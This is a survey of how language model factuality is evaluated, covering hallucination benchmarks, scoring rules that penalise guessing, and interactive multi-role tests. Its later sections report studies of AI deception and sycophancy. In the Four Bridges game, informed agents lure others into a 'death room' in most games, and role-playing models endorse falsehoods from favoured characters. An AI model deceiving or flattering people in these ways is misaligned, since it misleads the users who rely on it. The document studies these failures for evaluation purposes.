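# Designing interactive, process-oriented evaluations of language model factuality

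## What do factuality benchmarks measure, and what makes one interactive or process-oriented?

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and generate new text in reply to a prompt. Much of what they generate is correct, but some statements are false or have no evidence behind them, even though they read just as fluently. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A factuality benchmark is a standard test for hallucinations, with a set of questions or tasks, a rule for grading the replies, and a score for comparing models. Most of these benchmarks give the model a fixed question and grade its final answer. Researchers have since added tests that have the model converse, search the web or interact with other programs, and that also grade the steps leading to the answer.

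### Hallucination and groundedness

A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that the relevant evidence does not support, but studies differ over which evidence is relevant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by support rather than truth, so an output is a hallucination if neither the knowledge stored in the model nor the documents in its context support it.

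The number of hallucinations a benchmark reports depends on how it defines them. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, which they classify as an intrinsic hallucination. Fan and colleagues distinguish reasoning errors, such as "1+1=3", from hallucinations, so they would probably leave these answers out of their hallucination rate.

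Groundedness is the narrower property that an identifiable source, such as a cited article or a document in the prompt, supports the claim. A claim can have this support and still be false, or be true without it. For example, if an annual report misprints the company's founding year, a summary that repeats the error is grounded but false. A summary that gives the correct year from the model's memory is true but ungrounded, because the report doesn't support it.

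*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of four tests from Google, distinguishes factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to general world knowledge. Its results suggest that these are separate abilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on the test with supplied documents (69.9% to 36.2%) but lower on the test of memory (30.7% to 57.1%). The tests differ in difficulty, so percentages can't be compared directly between them, but a single factuality score would hide the change in the models' ranking.

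A test against supplied documents also measures whether the model follows the instruction to use nothing else, as Fan and colleagues point out. A test against stored knowledge has a different weakness, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. *HalluLens* (2025) builds tasks from Wikipedia articles, assuming that the leading models trained on them. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have its information from somewhere else, in which case disagreement with Wikipedia proves little. They instead require the model to cite a source for its factual claims, and then check the source.

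### Two standard methods

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, the best-known test of short answers. Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and attached a supporting web page. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The annotators kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third annotator answered a random 1,000 of the remaining 4,326 questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty.

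A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. "Not attempted" covers abstention, when the tested model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The benchmark's two measures are the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Their harmonic mean, the F-score, combines them into a single number. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with two of the grades.

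In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the SimpleQA question set included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and that many other questions shared a source document or had disputed answers. They removed duplicates, dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers, rebalanced topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which reduced the set to 1,073 questions. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Cleaning made the test easier, and the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, rose to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, which left 1,000, and the score fell to 55.6%, almost the same as on the original set. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how hard its makers chose to make the test, and comparisons between models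 are more informative than the scores themselves.

Long answers need a different procedure because one reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a reply into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own, and verifies each one. It then reports precision, the proportion of claims found to be true. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" makes one claim about her birthplace, one about her birth year and one about her number of prizes. The first two are true and the third is false, since she won two, so the sentence has a precision of two thirds.

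SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses a search engine to automate the checking of claims. It appeared in 2024 together with LongFact, a collection of open-ended prompts. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model first extracts the atomic claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone. For each claim, it then writes a search query, sends it to Google through a commercial interface, reads the results and writes the next query based on them. After five rounds, the model judges whether the collected results support the claim. The interface returns only short snippets of each page, so SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported if the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. This is mainly a problem for technical facts rather than those found in any encyclopedia.

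A reply can also score 100% on precision by making one safe claim and stopping. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues' test of questions about images scores each reply on whether it covers the facts that human annotators marked as essential, and on whether it avoids contradicting the annotators' list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro finished within two points of each other on the combined measure, but the separate scores show a difference in style. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in more of its replies (64.7%, against 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro), while Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4%, against 59.9% for GPT-5).

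### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Guessing someone's birthday therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even though the guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never among the best replies under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This holds however the model works, including when it has web search but the search fails to settle the question. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

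They treat grading as only one cause of hallucination. Initial training on text already produces errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they predict that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage. They use benchmark grading to explain why later training, which is partly meant to remove such errors, leaves so many in place.

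SimpleQA's F-score reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. With N questions, *a* attempts and *c* correct answers, the score is 2*c*/(N + *a*). One more attempt adds 1 to *a* and has probability *p* of adding 1 to *c*, so the expected score rises whenever *p* exceeds half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore raise its expected score with any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers.

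Kalai and colleagues turn that suggestion into a rule with a stated confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose confidence in its answer is *c*, the expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. Set *t* at 0.75. The penalty is then 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this place, which does not agree with its own formula.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. At a confidence of 0.8 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer.

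School examinations have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold, and that established benchmarks should adopt it, because another specialised hallucination test would do little to change incentives. They concede that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that classifying responses only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and degrees of error.

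Applying the rule to the results of Haas and colleagues shows how much it matters. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 | −138.7 |
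| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

GPT-4.1 is twice as accurate as Claude Opus 4, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers, so Claude Opus 4 scores higher under any serious penalty for errors. At *t* = 0.75, Claude Opus 4 ranks first among all thirteen models in the study. The models were not told about a penalty, so these figures do not predict how they would perform if they were. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than all thirteen, and this is a reason to report the share of questions attempted alongside any penalised score.

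Some evaluators instead discourage models from declining to answer. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version of *SimpleQA Verified* and reports plain accuracy. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the scores mixed knowledge with willingness to answer. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that there is no penalty for being wrong and that the model should give its single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare models' stored knowledge more fairly, but they no longer show whether a model would admit ignorance without the instruction, which is most of what a user worried about hallucination wants to know.

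### How near the ceiling the tests are

Short-answer benchmarks leave little room for improvement when models can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, perhaps two points of possible improvement remain. LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' claims, lists 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, though all 44 of its SimpleQA entries are self-reported and unverified. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect performance on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing memory. Benchmarks of long answers on well-documented subjects also leave little room for improvement. According to Fan and colleagues, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact has fallen to around 1%, even without browsing.

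The FACTS suite leaves more room for improvement. Its overall score is the average of four accuracies, and the best model in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on questions that require search, 76.4% on memory, 69.0% on supplied documents and 46.1% on images. As of 25 March 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead, with 85.56% on search and 78.93% on memory, gains of about 1.8 and 2.5 points.

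High scores with search are thus limited to questions that have a single short answer published on a web page. They do not carry over to open conversation on specialised subjects, where Fan and colleagues still measured a hallucination rate of about 30% for the strongest model with web search. Wei and colleagues had left open whether accuracy in short answers correlates with accuracy in long ones.

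### What makes an evaluation interactive

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song et al., 2026) starts by describing any evaluation as a mapping, E: X → Y. X is the set of things the evaluator accepts as evidence, Y is the set of possible judgments (scores, rankings, a pass or a fail), and E is the procedure for getting from the evidence to a judgment. In SimpleQA, X contains the model's final replies, E compares them with reference answers and averages the results, and Y consists of a few percentages. Benchmarks can differ in any of these three parts, and the evidence a benchmark accepts limits how well it can support a claim about a model.

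By their definition, an evaluation is interactive when its evidence includes trajectories from consequential interaction and it uses them to judge the performance of the whole system. A trajectory is the full record of the interaction: messages, searches, tool results, intermediate claims and the final answer. Interaction is consequential if the system repeatedly acts on and responds to something outside itself, its earlier actions affect what it encounters next, and this effect matters to the judgment.

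Xuan and colleagues use three boundary cases to show what the definition leaves out:

- A scripted dialogue is not interactive. If someone has written ten questions about a court case in advance, the fourth question is the same whether the third answer was right or invented. Such a test can still catch a model that reuses its own earlier mistake, because its previous answers remain in the context. It cannot show what happens when a user takes up the mistake and asks more about it.
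- Tool calls are not enough if they are only hidden computation, with no effect on the evidence or on the state of the environment.
- Hidden reasoning alone is not interaction. The text that a model writes out for itself before answering may be useful evidence where the evaluator can see it, but nothing outside the model responds to it.

A short task with a single search can count as interactive or process-oriented if the search result changes the information available to the model and the evaluator takes this into account. It doesn't matter whether developers call the system an "agent", a label they use for systems that act through tools over many steps.

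Factuality benchmarks involve two design choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the input is fixed or depends on the model's behaviour. The second is whether the measure uses only the final answer or final state (an outcome measure) or uses the steps (a process measure). SAFE splits a long answer into atomic claims, but it is still an outcome measure because every claim comes from the finished text.

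| | Outcome measure | Process measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Static input** | SimpleQA: one fixed question, one graded answer | A fixed question, such as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, with a grade for each step of the written reasoning |
| **Interactive input** | FACTS Search: the model writes its own search queries, and a judge grades the final answer | HalluHard: a simulated user asks follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, and a judge checks the claims made along the way |

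FACTS Search is hard to classify. Its input is interactive because the model's queries determine which pages it reads. But the accuracy score excludes the queries, and Xuan and colleagues would say that an evaluation that judges only the final output is still centred on the response. They find this combination common. The largest cluster in their survey of interactive benchmarks records trajectories but scores only task success. Benchmarks that fully fit the lower right-hand cell are rarer, though DeepHalluBench, which tests agents that research a question on the web, also belongs there.

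The difference between measuring outcomes and measuring process matters whenever systems can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose two systems both correctly report the year a treaty came into force. The first read the year in the treaty's text. The second opened a page that gave a different year, ignored it and answered from memory. An outcome measure gives both the same score, even though the second system was right by luck and may get the next treaty wrong.

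Process measures require choices about what counts as good process, which a sceptic may call a matter of taste compared with checking an answer against a fact. Xuan and colleagues accept that these choices exist, but argue that a score based on success alone also makes one, because it treats all successful routes as equally good. They recommend process measures that an outsider can check, such as failed tool calls or recovery from an error that the tester planted, and they recommend reporting outcome and process separately instead of combining them into one score. Their position paper does not test whether this approach better predicts behaviour in use.

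Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that static tests have advantages: their results are comparable, easy to aggregate and repeatable. Every model gets the same questions, and a thousand or more short items give a stable average. On FACTS Search, the 95% confidence intervals for most models are about two points either way. Fixed questions also let Google DeepMind (2025) publish 3,513 examples and leave a private set with Kaggle, the competition platform, which runs the tests so that developers cannot train on the hidden questions. In an interactive test, a change in the retry budget, the tools or the simulated user's behaviour can alter the conversation, so two laboratories that report scores on the same benchmark may have run different tests.

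Interactive evaluation can also cost more. A SimpleQA item takes one short reply and one short grading call. A trajectory may need many model calls, a simulated user, stored logs, repeated runs and a judge that reads all of it, which smaller research groups may not be able to afford. Xuan and colleagues therefore want interaction only where the claim depends on it. A fixed list of questions is better for measuring how many birthdays a model has memorised.

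## Which roles does a multi-role evaluation need, and what does each add?

A test such as SimpleQA has two roles, a target model that answers and a judge that grades. An interactive test also needs something that responds to the target model, and its designers have to decide what each participant knows and may do. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using three roles: the target model, an examiner and a grader. Other designs include a simulated user, an opponent, a peer or a source of information, each of which can expose factual errors that a fixed question would miss.

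| Role | What it knows | What it may do | Factual failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Its training, its instructions and the conversation so far | Answer, ask, search or abstain | Reusing its own earlier error as a premise |
| User | A goal, and whatever the target model has told it | Ask follow-up questions, misunderstand, object | Giving up a correct answer under pressure, or elaborating on an invention that the user believed |
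| Opponent | A secret, or a falsehood to defend | Argue, conceal, mislead | Preferring a persuasive falsehood to a true statement |
| Peer | Some of the facts, perhaps not those the target model has | Share, question, agree | Rejecting a true report, or adopting a colleague's error |
| Information source | A collection of documents or comments | Return evidence, which may be incomplete or contradictory | Misreading the evidence or ignoring it |
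| Examiner | The reference evidence and the conversation so far | Choose each question in light of earlier answers | Contradicting an earlier answer, or accepting a false premise that fits the conversation |
| Judge | The reference evidence and the full record | Label claims and steps without taking part | Reaching a correct answer by way of a false claim |

Few tests need all seven roles. Each extra participant requires more model calls and can make its own mistakes, so it is worth including only if the designers want to measure the failure it exposes. One program can also fill two roles. Li and colleagues' examiner speaks as a user with a practical goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for a restaurant's restroom, but it has access to the reference evidence. Real users lack that evidence, so they may believe an invented answer and base their next question on it.

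Peers are easy to include but hard to score. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues warn that evaluations of debates between models rely on consensus, majority votes or a judge's overall score, which can miss agents that agree too readily, an agent that dominates the others, and a group that settles too early.

### One episode from initial state to stopping rule

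This invented example follows the procedure of CEDI, Li and colleagues' framework. An image shows a cake and a kettle on a table. Human annotators have described it as a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them. This graph has three objects (table, cake, kettle) and two relations (cake on table, kettle on table). The examiner receives the graph, and the target model receives only the image. Before the conversation starts, the examiner writes a scenario in which the user is preparing a birthday party, and selects the part of the graph relevant to that scenario.

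1. The examiner picks the cake and asks a regular question: what is on the table? The target model mentions a cake with a knife beside it. There is no knife.
2. The examiner stays with the cake and asks a follow-up question: can I use that knife to cut it? The target model says yes, which reuses its own invention as a premise.
3. The examiner asks an adversarial question about something plausible but absent: are there candles on the cake? The target model correctly says no.
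4. The examiner asks an unanswerable question, which presupposes something that isn't there. Li and colleagues give the example "What is the man using to eat the cake?" for an image without a man. The target model points out that there is no man.
5. After a number of turns fixed in advance, the examiner stops and the grader reads the transcript.

The grader converts the transcript into a second scene graph and computes the graph edit distance, the lowest total weight of the changes that turn it into the annotators' graph. If every change has a weight of 1, removing the knife and its relation to the cake contributes 2 to the distance. Adding the kettle, which the target model never mentioned, and its relation to the table contributes another 2. The distance is therefore 4, half from hallucination and half from omission. Li and colleagues also compute a version that counts only the invented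 content.

The stopping rule affects what a test can find. If the examiner had stopped at the first hallucination, they would never have seen the reuse of the knife. A time limit affects how much each model can say. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) run a game with 35 seconds of discussion followed by 35 seconds in which players can also commit to a move. The game doesn't pause while a model computes, so slower models send fewer messages.

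To replay an episode, researchers need a record of:

- the initial state, including each role's private information, the seating order and any random draws;
- the model version, prompt and generation settings for every role;
- every message, with its recipients and the times at which the sender wrote it and the others received it;
- every search, tool result and action, and the state of the environment after each one;
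- the examiner's choices, such as the type of each question and the object it concerned;
- the reason the episode stopped, and the judge's prompts and labels.

Delivery matters in Four Bridges because messages can arrive late or be cut off by a length limit. Casey and colleagues classified each informed player's behaviour twice, once from what it wrote and once from what the others received, and the two classifications differed in 13 of 392 games. They also note that they reached the models through a service that neither sets nor reveals the providers' default generation settings. With a complete log from such a setup, others can grade the same episode again, but rerunning it may produce a different conversation.

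### Examiners that adapt to the answers

Li and colleagues compared CEDI with two simpler methods, one that asks for a short caption of the image and one that holds a conversation modelled on sample dialogues, without a scene graph. Human annotators marked the hallucinations. For InternVL3-8B, 15.0% of caption sentences contained a hallucination, compared with 6.4% of sentences in the simpler conversations and 26.6% in CEDI's. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 18.3%, 16.6% and 38.3%. Conversation alone therefore didn't raise the rate per sentence for these models, and the choice of questions seems to matter more.

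Trick questions explain only part of the effect. For three models, Li and colleagues measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the annotations. Removing the adversarial and unanswerable questions lowered this share from 48.6% to 45.2%, still far above the 29.1% for captions. However, the simpler conversations reached 44.4% on this automatic measure, so the advantage of the scene graph depends on how errors are counted.

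The clearest evidence for interactive evaluation comes from comparing similar interviews in which the target model could or could not see its earlier answers. When it could not see them, roughly 21–25% of the objects it mentioned after the opening turns were absent from the annotations. When it could, the rate started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation and then levelled off at about 30%. Models also changed correct descriptions of an object when the examiner asked about it again, an error that no single question can reveal. Of four published methods for reducing hallucination in such models, only one consistently helped in these conversations.

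*FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) splits the examiner's work between several agents. An Appraiser lists kinds of claims to test, an Inquirer writes the test cases and a Quality Inspector checks them. The target model judges whether each claim is factual, non-factual or impossible to settle from the information given, and justifies its verdict. An Evaluator grades each reply from 1 to 10, and a Prober uses the record to write further cases. The Appraiser then adds new kinds of claims in areas where the target model did badly. Each case is still a single question and reply, so the test adapts between questions rather than within a conversation.

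The main measure is the share of replies graded 3 or below. Across thirteen models, it ranged from 12.0% for GPT-4o to 57.3% for Llama 2 13B. Lin and colleagues separately count replies with a correct verdict but a faulty justification, which made up 3.6% of GPT-4o's replies. In one example, GPT-4o correctly accepted that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day but converted this to 91 cm instead of 88.9 cm.

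FACT-AUDIT also shows what an information source adds. GPT-4o received a low grade on 23.1% of cases with only the claim, 15.4% with a simulated thread of social-media comments added, and 10.6% with evidence from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were higher but fell in the same order (68.8%, 45.3% and 38.2%). A test with only the claim cannot distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that misuses the evidence for it, and these results suggest that both problems are common.

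An adaptive examiner finds weaknesses efficiently, but its error rate is hard to interpret. Let *p*(*x*) be how often a claim *x* occurs in the world, *q*(*x*) how often the examiner asks about it, and *F*(*x*) how badly the model does on it. Lin and colleagues start from the standard formula for importance sampling, a way of correcting for an uneven sample:

E*ₚ*[*F*(*x*)] = E*_q*[*F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)].

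The ratio *p*/*q* reduces the weight of claims that the examiner asks about too often. Suppose a model fails on 40% of statistical claims and 10% of all others, and statistical claims make up 5% of what people check but half of the test. The failure rate in use is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%, while the test reports 25%. Lin and colleagues can't calculate the ratio in practice, so they leave it out and treat the result as an upper bound. Their rates therefore don't estimate how often a model errs in use. Each model's rate also comes partly from questions written for that model alone. The share of low grades fell and then leveled off as the Prober asked more questions, so it isn't clear that its later questions were harder.

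### Speakers with loyalties or a case to argue

A model's judgment of a claim may depend on who states it. *SHARP* (Kong, Luo et al., 2024) tests this with models trained to play fictional characters. The target model plays a protagonist such as Harry Potter, another character makes a claim and asks the protagonist to agree, and a judge labels the reply as for, against or neutral. The 1,153 claims come from a database of common knowledge, with half of them made false. Five role-playing systems produced 43,838 exchanges.

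The sycophancy rate (SR) is the share of false claims that the protagonist fails to reject, and the adversary rate (AR) is the share of true claims that he fails to accept. Both rates were affected by the protagonist's loyalty to the character making the claim. For claims in English, protagonists endorsed false claims about 9 percentage points more often when they came from characters they liked than from characters they disliked. They also rejected true claims about 14 points more often when a disliked character made them.

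Kong and colleagues combine the two rates into a score for character relationship fidelity, which is the average of SR − AR for each liked character and AR − SR for each disliked one. A protagonist who agrees with every friend and contradicts every enemy gets the maximum of 100%. One who always judges claims correctly has an SR and an AR of 0 and scores 0. The best result, 21.0%, came from ChatHaruhi in English, which failed to reject 53.4% of the false claims. The score measures loyalty, which may suit a game character, but a test of factuality should use the separate rates and the differences between speakers.

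*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) gives the other speaker a falsehood to defend. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One agent receives the correct answer and explains it neutrally, while another argues forcefully for a wrong answer. A third model reads both in random order, chooses one and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The paper calls the third model the judge, but here it is the target model because the test measures its errors.

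The persuasion override rate is the proportion of questions on which a model chooses the falsehood. The confidence-weighted version, CW-POR, divides the model's total confidence in its wrong choices by its total confidence in all its choices. If a model gets two of ten questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9 each and the other eight right with a confidence of 0.5 each, the plain rate is 20% and the weighted rate is 1.8/(1.8 + 4.0), or 31%.

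The study covered five openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and word limits from 30 to 300. Most models had their lowest weighted rate at about 90 to 120 words. Most also did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those written to mislead. But the study always presented the true answer neutrally and the false one forcefully, so the results don't separate the effect of persuasion from ignorance. A model that already believes sharks can't get cancer may choose that answer even without a forceful argument for it. Asking each model the same questions without the debate would show how many of its errors the argument caused.

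Neither SHARP nor the debate is interactive in Xuan and colleagues' sense, because researchers could write the other speaker's lines in advance and still measure the effect of loyalty or persuasion.

### Games of deception and efficiency

In a game, participants' results depend on one another. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, proposes a tournament of Two Truths and One Lie. Each model takes turns as a generator, which writes two true statements and a lie, and a detector, which tries to find the lie in other models' sets. The resulting matrix of generators against detectors is used to calculate a LieScore for how hard a model's lies are to detect and a DetectScore for how reliably it finds other models' lies. Random guessing would find the lie a third of the time. The experiments so far are preliminary and use several open models.

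*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are Werewolves, who eliminate a player each night and pretend to be innocent during the day. A Seer learns one player's role each night, a Doctor protects one player, and four Villagers have no special knowledge. During the day, the players debate and vote on whom to exile. The Villagers' side wins if it removes both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. Of 100 reported games, the Werewolves won 70, the Villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

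After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players rate how suspicious it seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. The system updates each player's suspicion by adding 70% of the new rating to 30% of the old value. For example, if a Villager's suspicion of someone is 0.4 and the Villager rates that player's next statement 0.9, the suspicion rises to 0.75. Detection accuracy is the agreement between the players' judgments and the speaker's own label.

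WOLF's results are difficult to use because its abstract and results section give conflicting figures. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with Werewolves deceptive in 31% of turns. The results section reports 324 statements, of which the speakers labelled 69.4% deceptive. At the stated average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 would come from ten games rather than a hundred. The labels are a more serious problem because they don't isolate lying, which also makes detection accuracy hard to interpret. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), almost the same proportion as the Werewolves (56 of 74, or 76%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers admitted to hedging and cautious omissions. The Doctor, an honest role, drew more suspicion than the Werewolves (60.8% to 53.3%).

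*The Cost of Knowing*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, introduces MAS-HQ, a competition without any lying. Two agents summarise the same collection of over 1,000 news passages, one from the beginning and the other from the end. After each summary an agent can continue, or pay to review its work, which also reveals its current performance and spending to the opponent. The score is

Q = (1/N) Σ (α*Hᵢ* − β*Pᵢ*),

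where N is the number of passages, *Hᵢ* is the consistency of summary *i* with its passage (from 0 to 1), *Pᵢ* is a penalty for the resources used, and α and β are fixed weights. The agent with the higher Q wins.

MAS-HQ is more relevant to hallucination than Werewolf is, because its errors are unintended. But winning is a poor measure of accuracy. In four of the seven matches in the main results, the winner had the lower average consistency and made up for it by using fewer resources. The differences in consistency were also below 0.01 in every match. Researchers interested in factuality should report *H* and resource use separately.

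### Unintended error and instructed lying

The main objection to games such as Werewolf is that they test deception rather than hallucination. A hallucinating model presents a false claim as fact without being told to, while a model playing a Werewolf is following its instructions when it makes a false claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from being wrong, hallucinating, and saying something false without deceptive intent. A model could lie very well in a game and rarely hallucinate, or lie badly and hallucinate often.

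Smith and colleagues also question whether instructed lying is good evidence of deception. A model that plays a deceptive character may be complying with a request for fiction, and a prompt may change what the model treats as true instead of inducing it to lie. An observer who sees only a false statement can't tell these cases apart. Agarwal and colleagues ask speakers to explain their labels to separate deliberate deception from mistakes, but the explanation comes from the model whose honesty is in question.

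Two Truths and One Lie argues that fixed tests become too easy as models improve, while a game between models can become harder, because better liars give detectors a harder task without anyone writing new questions. This is a good argument for the DetectScore, since finding a false statement among plausible ones usually takes knowledge as well as attention to style. It is much weaker for the LieScore, which rises when a model writes more convincing falsehoods.

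The reply also doesn't explain who checks the two truths. If a generator wrongly believes one of them, its set contains two false statements, and a well-informed detector that picks the unintended one loses the point. The generator's hallucination then counts as a successful lie. Preventing this requires checking the statements against outside evidence, which reintroduces much of the work of writing an answer key. A relative score also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. If every model in the tournament began to hallucinate twice as much, their ranking might stay the same.

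Some studies cover cases between accidental error and instructed lying. *AI-LieDar* (2024) gives agents goals that conflict with the truth, such as selling a used car with flaws, and has them talk to simulated humans. Casey and colleagues give no instruction to deceive. In their game Four Bridges, four agents choose between three rooms with food and one "death room", and only one agent knows which is which. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing a room get 1 each, and larger groups get nothing. An agent who enters the death room loses a point. The informed agent can therefore gain if another agent goes to the death room.

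Eight leading models played 392 games, and the informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of them. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, including staying silent, and assign each game a single category. Almost all the deceptive games fall under luring another agent to the death room or withholding the warning. Only one falls under false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, although other games may contain such statements too. A judge that only checks whether claims are true could miss most of this behaviour.

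The uninformed agents make an error that is closer to an ordinary factuality failure. When the informed agent honestly warned the others, they often challenged the warning, and those who did entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't. Rejecting a true report is an unintended failure, and it can only occur when another speaker makes the report. This suggests that a factuality test can let other participants lie but should instruct the target model to tell the truth. Agarwal and Khanna's debate does this, since only the persuasive agent has to defend a falsehood.

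### Why a win rate depends on the opponents

A win rate depends on the abilities of both sides. In *Carrot-Parsnip*, a social deduction game described on the forum LessWrong, a group of Carrots must find and eliminate the one Parsnip among them. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played every role in 250 games, and the Carrots won 25.2%, compared with the 20% they would win by eliminating someone at random. Either the model has a slight ability to detect deception or it is bad at deceiving, and games between copies of one model can't show which. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) found that, across 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at producing deception than at detecting it, a difference that a single win rate would hide.

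Even when a score covers only one ability, the choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A's lies fool detector X 60% of the time and detector Y 20% of the time, while model B's lies fool X 40% of the time and Y 50% of the time. In a tournament with three detectors like X and one like Y, A averages 50% and B averages 42.5%. With one detector like X and three like Y, the same models average 30% and 47.5%, so B ranks first.

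The side a model plays can also affect the result. When GPT-4o mini and Grok 3 beta played each other in MAS-HQ, the agent that read the passages in reverse order won both times, whichever model it was, by 0.004 and 0.014 points of Q. Two copies of Grok 3 beta finished 0.027 apart, a larger gap that can't be due to one model being better than the other.

Casey and colleagues controlled for opponents. Each model was the informed agent in 49 games and met each of the other seven equally often, and the software randomised the seating order and the players' names. The rates are therefore comparable across models, but they still depend on what the players are told. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Comparing a new model with these eight would therefore require the same instructions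 and the same set of opponents.

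## Can a language model stand in for the human user?

Interactive tests usually have a language model play the user, because people are slow and expensive to recruit and never hold the same conversation twice. Designers give this user simulator a goal, some background facts and an instruction to write as a customer or patient would. If it behaves differently from a real user, the test doesn't reproduce the conditions the target model will meet in use. Most of the evidence on such differences comes from customer service, and only a few studies examine factual claims directly.

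Much of the work uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with different switches. The agent must follow the company's policies as it looks up and changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

### The User-Sim Index

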